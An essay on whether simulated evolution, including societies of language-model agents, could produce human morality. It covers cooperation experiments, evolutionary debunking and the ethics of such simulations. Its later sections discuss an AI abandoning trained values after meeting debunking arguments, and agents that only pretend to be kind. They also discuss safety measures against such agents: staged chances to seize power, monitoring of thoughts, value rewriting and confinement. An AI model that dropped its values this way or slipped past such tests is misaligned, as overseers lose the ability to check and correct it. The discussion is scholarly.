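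The first generation in a simulation has no parents to learn from. Human ancestors never faced this problem because each had a mother, and moral teaching could develop gradually from the care that apes already gave their young. Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies with helpless children survived only with a built-in parental instinct. A designer who starts with early humans would have to supply adults who already know how to raise a child, and what those adults approve of or punish would influence every later generation.

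## Can a simulation borrow the results of real history?

A designer who needs a first generation of competent adults could get them from a large language model, an AI system trained on a vast amount of mostly human writing to predict and produce text. That writing includes advice columns, court judgments and family quarrels, so the model starts with much of what human moral history produced. Since about 2023, researchers have been filling simulated societies with agents that run on such models. These agents can talk, hold grudges and give reasons, which no agent in the cake model could do. But if their society turns out to be fair or forgiving, the agents may have started that way because of the text their model was trained on.

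Models pick up some moral judgement from text alone, before developers train them to be helpful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used a method that looks for answers to moral questions that fit together, without a human indicating which are right. On two standard sets of questions, this worked better than asking the models directly or asking chatbots. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal activity. It also lists weaknesses, such as accepting a principle but judging particular cases against it, or changing justifications to suit whoever is asking. An agent built on such a model starts with a lot of knowledge about morality but may lack a stable morality of its own.

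### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, put language-model agents in a hunter-gatherer world described in text. Agents lose health over time and when they are injured. Gathering plants is safe but yields little. Hunting yields more but can injure the hunter, so it works better in groups. Agents can also share food, send messages, rob, fight and have children. A newborn has so little health that it usually needs others to feed it.

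Each run begins with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern, kin-focused agents about their relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generates each agent's actions from a prompt that describes the agent's type.

In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents talked for two rounds before each action, and everyone could see everyone else's type. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. A type survived if at least one member was alive at step 80, so several types could survive the same run.

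| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline because they accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared within their coalitions and shut out those who gave nothing. With only one round of talk, kin-focused agents often received no clear offer to hunt together and so avoided the risk. When agents' types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, whereas universal agents didn't need to judge anyone.

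Zhou and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of judging others helps determine which morality wins. This is an interesting idea that agents with fixed strategies could hardly have suggested, but the survival counts support it only loosely. The researchers say universal agents led when there was little time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived more of those runs. They also describe selfishness as strongly disfavoured in every setting, yet selfish agents survived the baseline as often as reciprocal ones. Universal agents survived all four runs in which types were hidden, but even that could be luck. They survived eight of the 12 baseline and hidden-type runs, and if hiding types made no difference, those eight would include all four hidden-type runs about 14% of the time.

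The selfish agents also had a handicap. A purely selfish agent has no reason to reproduce, so the researchers had these agents produce children but give them no care, whereas real cheats often love their children. Newborns in the simulation usually needed feeding, so this lack of care could end a lineage however much its members gained by robbing others.

A more basic limit is that the researchers wrote the moral types into the prompts, and children inherit their parents' type without mutation, so selection can remove a type but no new type can appear. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow instructions, and say that the emergent result is which type comes to dominate. The study therefore tests which of four human-designed moralities survives in a particular world. Because even the selfish agents run on a model that can explain what a promise is, the study can't test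 whether morality would arise in a world without any.

When two other language models replaced GPT-5-mini in the baseline, kin-focused agents again dominated most runs, so the result is probably not a quirk of one model. The simulation could still be borrowing from real history, since all three models learned from human text.

Other researchers have added mutation. In Suzuki and Arita's *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), each agent's gene is a short personality description, which a language model mutates to be slightly more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly invade the population. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) has a model rephrase descriptions of about ten words over 40 generations, and similar starting pools can lead to quite different strategies. New personalities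 can appear in both studies, but a language model writes every one, and Suzuki and Arita also define the direction of each mutation in human moral terms.

### The same game with different models

If selection produces the morality in these societies, changing the language model should make little difference. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared three models, since replaced by their developers, and found a large difference. Each society had 12 agents, who started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had recently given and some of the history of the recipient's partners. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each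 run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Cooperation took hold in three of the five runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several societies running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed. In the strategies Vallinder and Hughes present as typical, the opening donation rose from 40% to 62% over the ten generations for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. Letting agents punish others by giving up some of their own resources widened the gap. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer, while Claude agents punished in fewer than one in 1,000 and became somewhat richer.

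Newer models also differ in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games without any selection. Their scores for coordinating with a partner were similar, but their rates of cooperation in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while in one Google line it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

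These differences can persist under selection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let populations of 12 agents evolve until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes started out equally common and no moves went wrong, cooperation won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When aggressive agents started as the majority and moves sometimes went wrong, 52% to 77% of populations ended up aggressive, depending on the combination. The company behind the model was the best predictor of the outcome. But each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming ability could explain part of the pattern.

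To remove that problem, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used a single model to translate the strategies of models from four Chinese companies. Aggression won in 1% of populations for Alibaba's model but 9% for DeepSeek's, so programming ability can't explain all of the difference between models.

Selection can also override a cooperative start. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote "collective" and "selfish" strategies for many-player games. A population of 512 simulated users then copied successful peers, using the same kind of rule as the guilt model. In one game, players could contribute to a common fund, which was doubled and divided equally. A player who put in 1 unit got back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came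 to dominate and overall welfare was low. Players saw only how many others had contributed, so they couldn't single out those who hadn't.

Gossip can make individuals accountable. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to pursue their own interests in a donation game where no pair met twice. Without gossip, agents running on six of eight models never cooperated in the open-ended version, and those running on the other two cooperated 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could comment publicly on donors, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%. When the game had a known end, models designed for extended reasoning mostly stopped cooperating, but some ordinary chat models kept cooperating against their own interests.

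The gossip experiment shows how agents that already understand reputation respond to gossip. Nothing in the experiment is inherited, so it can't show whether gossip would make a lineage start to care about reputation, as a simulation of ancestral life would need to do.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, all three language models faced the same payoffs and the same selection. The cake model shows that selection can lead different starting populations to different outcomes, but in this experiment each language model generated both the starting population and every later variation. The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that the language models started with different dispositions. A difference in general ability is less likely to be the main cause, given how similarly Affonso's models coordinated.

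Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation to how companies train their models after the initial training on text, though the data can't prove this. If Affonso is right, the agents' behavior reflects recent company decisions about how an assistant should behave, as well as human history. Those decisions can change with the next release, and they aren't evidence of how humans became moral.

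### What a neutral control adds

Vallinder and Hughes suggest another possible cause. Newcomers running on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while newcomers running on GPT-4o were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite strategies in one direction, a population will drift that way even without selection. Researchers can measure this drift with a neutral control, which leaves selection out.

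*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

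When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The model that rewrote the instructions was told only to vary the text. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and were told nothing about payment or bankruptcy, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, agents got about 37% right and used about 310 tokens. In the neutral control, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

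| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the control, perhaps because rewriting tended to make the instructions more elaborate. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but it would be unwise to ignore it. Without the control, selection would seem to account for the full 57-point improvement in the first market, but that market ended only 27 points above the control. In the second market, comparison with the control makes the effect of selection look larger, because accuracy fell there while it rose in the control.

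Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the increase in tokens in the first market, which wasn't clearly larger than the increase in the control.

Researchers could test generosity the same way, by repeating Vallinder and Hughes's experiment but choosing the survivors at random. If Claude societies still became more generous, the cause would mostly be the way Claude rewrites strategies rather than selection.

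### Selecting one trait and getting another

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though no agent lost money for a wrong answer. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy fell as a side effect. Biologists call traits that change together like this correlated traits.

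Any plan to breed agents for good character, including Kwa's, risks removing good dispositions along with bad ones. Suppose a designer breeds only from the agents that quarrel least. If the same tendency makes agents quarrel over food and object when someone cheats a stranger, both behaviors will gradually disappear. The designer wouldn't have intended to produce indifference to cheating, and wouldn't notice it if they measured only quarrels. They would need to track many dispositions during the breeding, including some that seem unrelated to its goal.

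### How to tell borrowed morality from evolved morality

Borrowing is hard to rule out, as a dispute about much simpler norms shows. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same symbol, and whole populations settled on the same one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned of such experiments from their training text and reproduced the results. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success.

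Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which symbol its population will choose. They had also found that a small, committed minority could overturn an established choice, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a script. This is a good defence when the options are arbitrary, but moral games often have well-known answers. In informal trials, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that most models, when asked, attributed their choices in the ultimatum game to the existing literature. A model's explanation of its own choices can be wrong, but an equal split of money among such agents is still very weak evidence that fairness evolved among them.

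Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, and consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training text. Combining controlled text with a neutral control, which is a run without selection, would give a much better test. Researchers would train one model on ordinary text and another on text without moral content. They would put agents running on each model in a world where agents can cheat and make amends, with no mention of morality in the prompts, and run the simulation with and without selection. The table shows whether agents should end up making amends under two simple hypotheses.

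| Training text | Selection | If the morality is borrowed | If it evolves during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary | No | Yes | No |
| No moral content | Yes | No | Yes |
| No moral content | No | No | No |

The first row covers experiments with ordinary models and selection, where both hypotheses predict the same result. The second row needs only a neutral control. The third is much harder because it needs a model trained on text without moral content, which is almost everywhere in human writing. Removing philosophy and sermons wouldn't be enough, since football reports are full of praise and blame, and even the word "thief" implies a judgement. A strict filter might leave too little text for a model to learn conversation. Researchers would also have to check the filtered model before the run, perhaps with the method that Alizadeh and colleagues used to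 draw out moral judgements.

The experiments by Zhou, Vallinder, Pilgrim and their colleagues all used ready-made models, so none is a test of this kind. Older simulations come closer in one respect, because their agents learned nothing from text. Waibel's robots evolved to share with relatives but developed nothing like guilt. But their brains were very simple, so guilt may have been missing because they lacked intelligence rather than because they lacked moral text.

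Researchers could run an easier test with an ordinary model by building a world where a familiar moral rule is harmful, such as one where repaying a favour spreads a fatal disease. If lineages came to avoid repaying favours and to condemn those who did, selection would have produced a norm that human writing rarely recommends. If agents kept repaying favours until they died out, the borrowed norm would have been too strong for selection to change in time. Agents could also work out how the disease spreads and change their behaviour without evolving, so researchers would need the neutral control here too.

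### Building in human social drives

Text records what people say about morality. A designer could instead borrow from the brain by finding the mechanisms that make people care about each other and building them into a machine. Jacob Cannell, who favours this approach, sees no need for evolutionary simulations. He points out that the Wright brothers saw birds turn by twisting their wings and built an aeroplane that did the same, without rerunning the evolution of flight. He adds that modern AI came from loosely copying the brain, which was far quicker than evolving one.

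The comparison is persuasive about speed. A designer who knew how compassion works could skip millions of years of selection and wouldn't depend on the accidents of a second run. But nobody can watch guilt form in a brain the way the Wright brothers could watch a bird's wings move. Experiments on prairie voles have linked consolation to the hormone oxytocin, but an engineer would also need to know what triggers the response, how it attaches to a particular companion and what makes it stop. If Byrnes is right that people are born with a limited set of drives and learn most of their values through them, there is less to copy, but the machine would still need an upbringing.

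It would also be harder to tell whether a copy of compassion worked than whether an aeroplane could fly, because a machine with a faulty copy might behave well for years before it encountered someone whose suffering it didn't recognise.

Aeroplanes also succeeded partly because engineers left out most of the bird, keeping the wings but not the feathers or flapping. A designer who wants reliable cooperation (standard A) can simplify in the same way. But standard C requires the particular intuitions humans have, which may depend on details that seem dispensable. Copying everything would bring in envy and cruelty too. These might be hard to remove if they share mechanisms with traits worth keeping, as anger at an insult may with anger at injustice.

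Cannell suspects that an altruistic machine may not need human values. It could instead aim to increase human empowerment, meaning people's ability to achieve whatever goals they turn out to have. This target is simpler, and Cannell expects it to be more stable. But pursuing it means no longer trying to reproduce human moral dispositions, and it fits poorly with some things people care about. For example, people often choose to make promises or have children, even though doing so closes off many options.

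## Would a successful simulation be trustworthy, and right to run?

If a simulation produced agents with human moral dispositions, researchers would learn a great deal about where human morality came from. It is less clear whether they would have any new reason to trust that morality, or whether they should have run the simulation.

### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) presents a problem for moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who saw kinship as a reason to harm someone, for example, would have left few descendants. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to moral truth.

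If natural selection shaped people's values with no relation to moral truth, people could have reached that truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might reply that people have since corrected their values by reasoning. Street answers that people can judge some of their values only by using other values they hold, so if selection distorted most of them, the values people use to make corrections are just as suspect.

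Realists could say instead that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street thinks it is simpler to say that parents who felt they ought to look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The idea that selection tracked the truth also can't easily explain why people so often feel that outsiders deserve worse treatment, a view many now think is false.

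Many realists think that basic moral truths hold everywhere, including inside a computer. If they are right, a successful simulation might not support Street, even though its designers would have programmed food, illness and rivals but no moral truths. Nobody could run a control in which cruelty was good and see whether the agents came to admire it.

The simulation wouldn't help realists much either. Suppose someone is 70% confident that parents owe more to their own children, and the simulated agents come to believe it too. If selection produces this belief 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the person should remain 70% confident. If selection produces it 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, their confidence should rise to 87.5%. The agents' agreement is evidence only if selection is more likely to produce the belief when it is true, which is the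 point in dispute.

Some realists defend that claim. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can escape one side of the dilemma if a particular moral claim is true and the other side if it is false.

Realists can also argue that selection might lead to true beliefs even if it didn't favor them for being true. If pain is bad, selection would have led creatures to the right view of it, because those that disliked pain avoided injury and left more descendants. This argument assumes that pain is bad, and Street points out that evolution would have led people to think so whether or not it is. A realist can fairly answer that everyone has to start from some beliefs. That answer is stronger for pain than for the treatment of outsiders, about which people start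 with conflicting beliefs.

Street rejects realism. She describes a constructivist alternative, on which a person's moral truths depend on which of their values would survive if they thought them all through together. Selection supplied many of the values people start with, so it is no coincidence that evolved values and moral truth overlap. People can still be wrong on this view, as when someone looks down on outsiders but that attitude would not survive such reflection.

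Constructivists have a particular reason to want agents that closely resemble humans. Darwin's intelligent bees might still approve of killing their brothers after centuries of reflection, and constructivism implies that they would not be mistaken.

### Choosing values for an AI

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, apply arguments like Street's to the question of what values an AI should have. They begin with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

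1. Selection strongly influenced a certain value.
2. Selection does not track moral truth.
3. People therefore lack justification for that value, unless they have some other support for it.

The argument can apply to all human values or only to some, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that animals matter less than people.

An AI developer might aim for human preferences, the result of a vote, or a moral principle. Dale and Saad argue that debunking matters for all three. It could rule out a principle, change what people want once they learn where a preference came from, or show that a vote was unfair if people had excluded digital minds only because of an evolved bias. Constructivism doesn't avoid the problem completely, because people who know a value's origin might reject it on reflection.

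An AI could also come across these arguments after its training and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could hide such arguments from a very capable AI, but training it to accept all of them would be dangerous. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribalism, it might reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. An agent from a breeding programme would have an especially good argument of this kind against its own values. If its designers had bred its ancestors for generosity, it would have acquired its generosity much as you acquired your belief about baobabs.

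As a safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their small example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, who wants to maximise well-being, a deontologist, who believes in strict duties, and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them made-up evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this is less suitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as in highway driving.

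The safeguard works only if members make different mistakes. If each of the three has an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, all three will accept it once in 1,000 times, but this rises to once in ten if they always make the same mistakes. Agents from a single simulation would share a history, and even agents from separate runs would have evolved under similar pressures. They might disagree about most things and still vote together against outsiders.

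### Which evolved traits should a designer keep?

Selection produced cruelty as well as kindness, and if Choi and Bowles are right about war, self-sacrifice and hostility to outsiders may have evolved together. Street imagines humans evolving more like lions. Males would often feel that they ought to kill young that weren't their own, and the mothers wouldn't hold it against them. A designer whose agents comfort their friends and despise strangers has to decide which trait to keep. Because the simulation produced both, the designer can't justify keeping one on the grounds that the simulation produced it.

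Finding out what caused each trait wouldn't settle the matter. If hostility disappeared when designers removed war, that would suggest hostility was a response to war rather than an insight into what outsiders deserve. But kindness to companions might also disappear when companions stopped being useful, and the same reasoning would then count against kindness.

The designer therefore has to use values the simulation did not supply. Those values come from upbringing, culture and argument, and partly from evolution, so Street's worry about correcting suspect values with other suspect values applies here too. The same problem arises outside simulations. People who campaigned against slavery, for example, used some of the values they had grown up with to criticise others. But the need for outside values limits what a simulation could contribute. A dog breeder can produce a gentle dog without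 knowing how to build one, but has to know what counts as gentle. Kwa's plan to breed agents with wide moral circles likewise depends on people who already think wide moral circles are good.

### Mind crime

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that a computation does to minds inside it. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI that models a man called Fred to predict his behaviour. A sufficiently detailed model of Fred would be a person, though perhaps not the same person as Fred. If the model was unhappy, its unhappiness would matter, and deleting the model could amount to murder. Arbital also lists detailed simulations of whole civilisations as possible cases. Bostrom thinks mind crime is especially hard to avoid when designers use evolution to produce human-like intelligence, at least if the process resembles natural evolution.

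The earlier estimate for the human lineage was based on 100,000 ancestors alive at a time for 2 million years. If they lived for 25 years on average, a single run would contain 8 billion lives. If half of them died as children, a common estimate for most of the human past, 4 billion children would die in each run. The 1,295 runs needed to test eight features of ancestral life would contain about 10 trillion lives. Sotala and Gloor argue that the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of human extinction.

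The people in the simulation might not feel anything. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a detailed computer copy of a human brain. They think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that such a copy is conscious and has interests that matter morally, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter about as much as a human's. If a simulation contained 8 billion such people, even a 1% chance for each would mean an expected 80 million whose interests matter that much. The chance might be lower for a simulation with very crude brains, but that simulation would also be less likely to reproduce human morality.

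### When safety requires mistreatment

Bradley and Saad's main concern is that making an AI safe can conflict with treating it well. They imagine Emma, an AI that a company builds from scans of thousands of people's brains. The company tests Emma by making her believe that she has escaped. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. She lives through about 10 million years of one stage of this process before the first customers can use her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company likely wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunted development and the denial of political rights.

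Safety measures for evolved agents would involve many of the same wrongs.

| Safety measure | What it is for | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staging chances to steal or seize power | Seeing what agents do when they think the chance is real | Deception |
| Monitoring agents' thoughts | Catching those that only pretend to be kind | Surveillance |
| Rewriting bad values | Making agents safe to release | Brainwashing |
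| Keeping agents in the simulation | Protecting people outside | Confinement |
| Deleting cruel lineages | Preventing their release | Destruction |

Some tests would also need victims, because trials that give agents power over weaker creatures would reveal abuse only when it happened, and those creatures might be able to suffer. Failed civilisations create a similar problem. If only one in ten were fit for the handover Christiano imagines, the designers would have to delete the other nine or keep them running.

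Bradley and Saad are not persuaded by the usual justifications, such as the idea that pleasure can make up for the harm. People can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that they once supported her pay rise, and a happy life for one agent doesn't compensate another that starved thousands of generations earlier.

Another justification is that a less ethical rival would otherwise do it first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Designers might also try to shape agents that gladly accept their treatment, but the agents can't consent to the process that gives them the values behind that acceptance.

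### Could the simulation be less cruel?

The moral objection tends to grow stronger as a simulation becomes more useful. Skyrms's basic cake model harms nobody, because it is only an equation, but for the same reason it can't show how guilt develops. A rerun with detailed brains, long childhoods and real losses would be much better evidence about human morality, but it would also be much more likely to contain people.

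Using simpler agents is the obvious compromise. Waibel's robots were enough to test when altruism towards relatives evolves. To study guilt, researchers would need agents with a single state that both discourages cheating and moves them to make amends. Nobody knows whether a state could do both without being unpleasant. Agents less like humans would also be harder to protect because, as Bradley and Saad point out, they might suffer in ways humans can't imagine.

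Designers might try to remove only the suffering. Street mentions patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report that they still feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Simulated agents could perhaps detect injuries this way. But being hurt would then matter much less to the victim, so selection might not favour sympathy for the injured or anger at those who injure them.

A smaller population would at least reduce the number of victims. With 500 ancestors alive at a time, a run would contain 40 million lives instead of 8 billion, but weakly favoured moral tendencies could again disappear by chance.

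The designers could also rescue agents at the point of death by moving them to a pleasant place outside the evolving population. Selection would work as before, because the rescued agents would have no more children. But the agents would still suffer before the rescue, and those left behind would still grieve. Running each rescued agent for another 25 years would double the computation.

A better option may be to base selection on births instead of deaths. Every agent could live a long and comfortable life while trusted partners had three children and known cheats had one. This would still reward a good reputation and might favour guilt. But it would remove famine, deadly disease and the deaths of neglected children. If Hrdy is right that babies who attracted more care were more likely to survive, a world where every baby survives would lack part of what made humans sympathetic. The agents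 might then lack care for the helpless, the disposition that would matter most if they ever had power over people.
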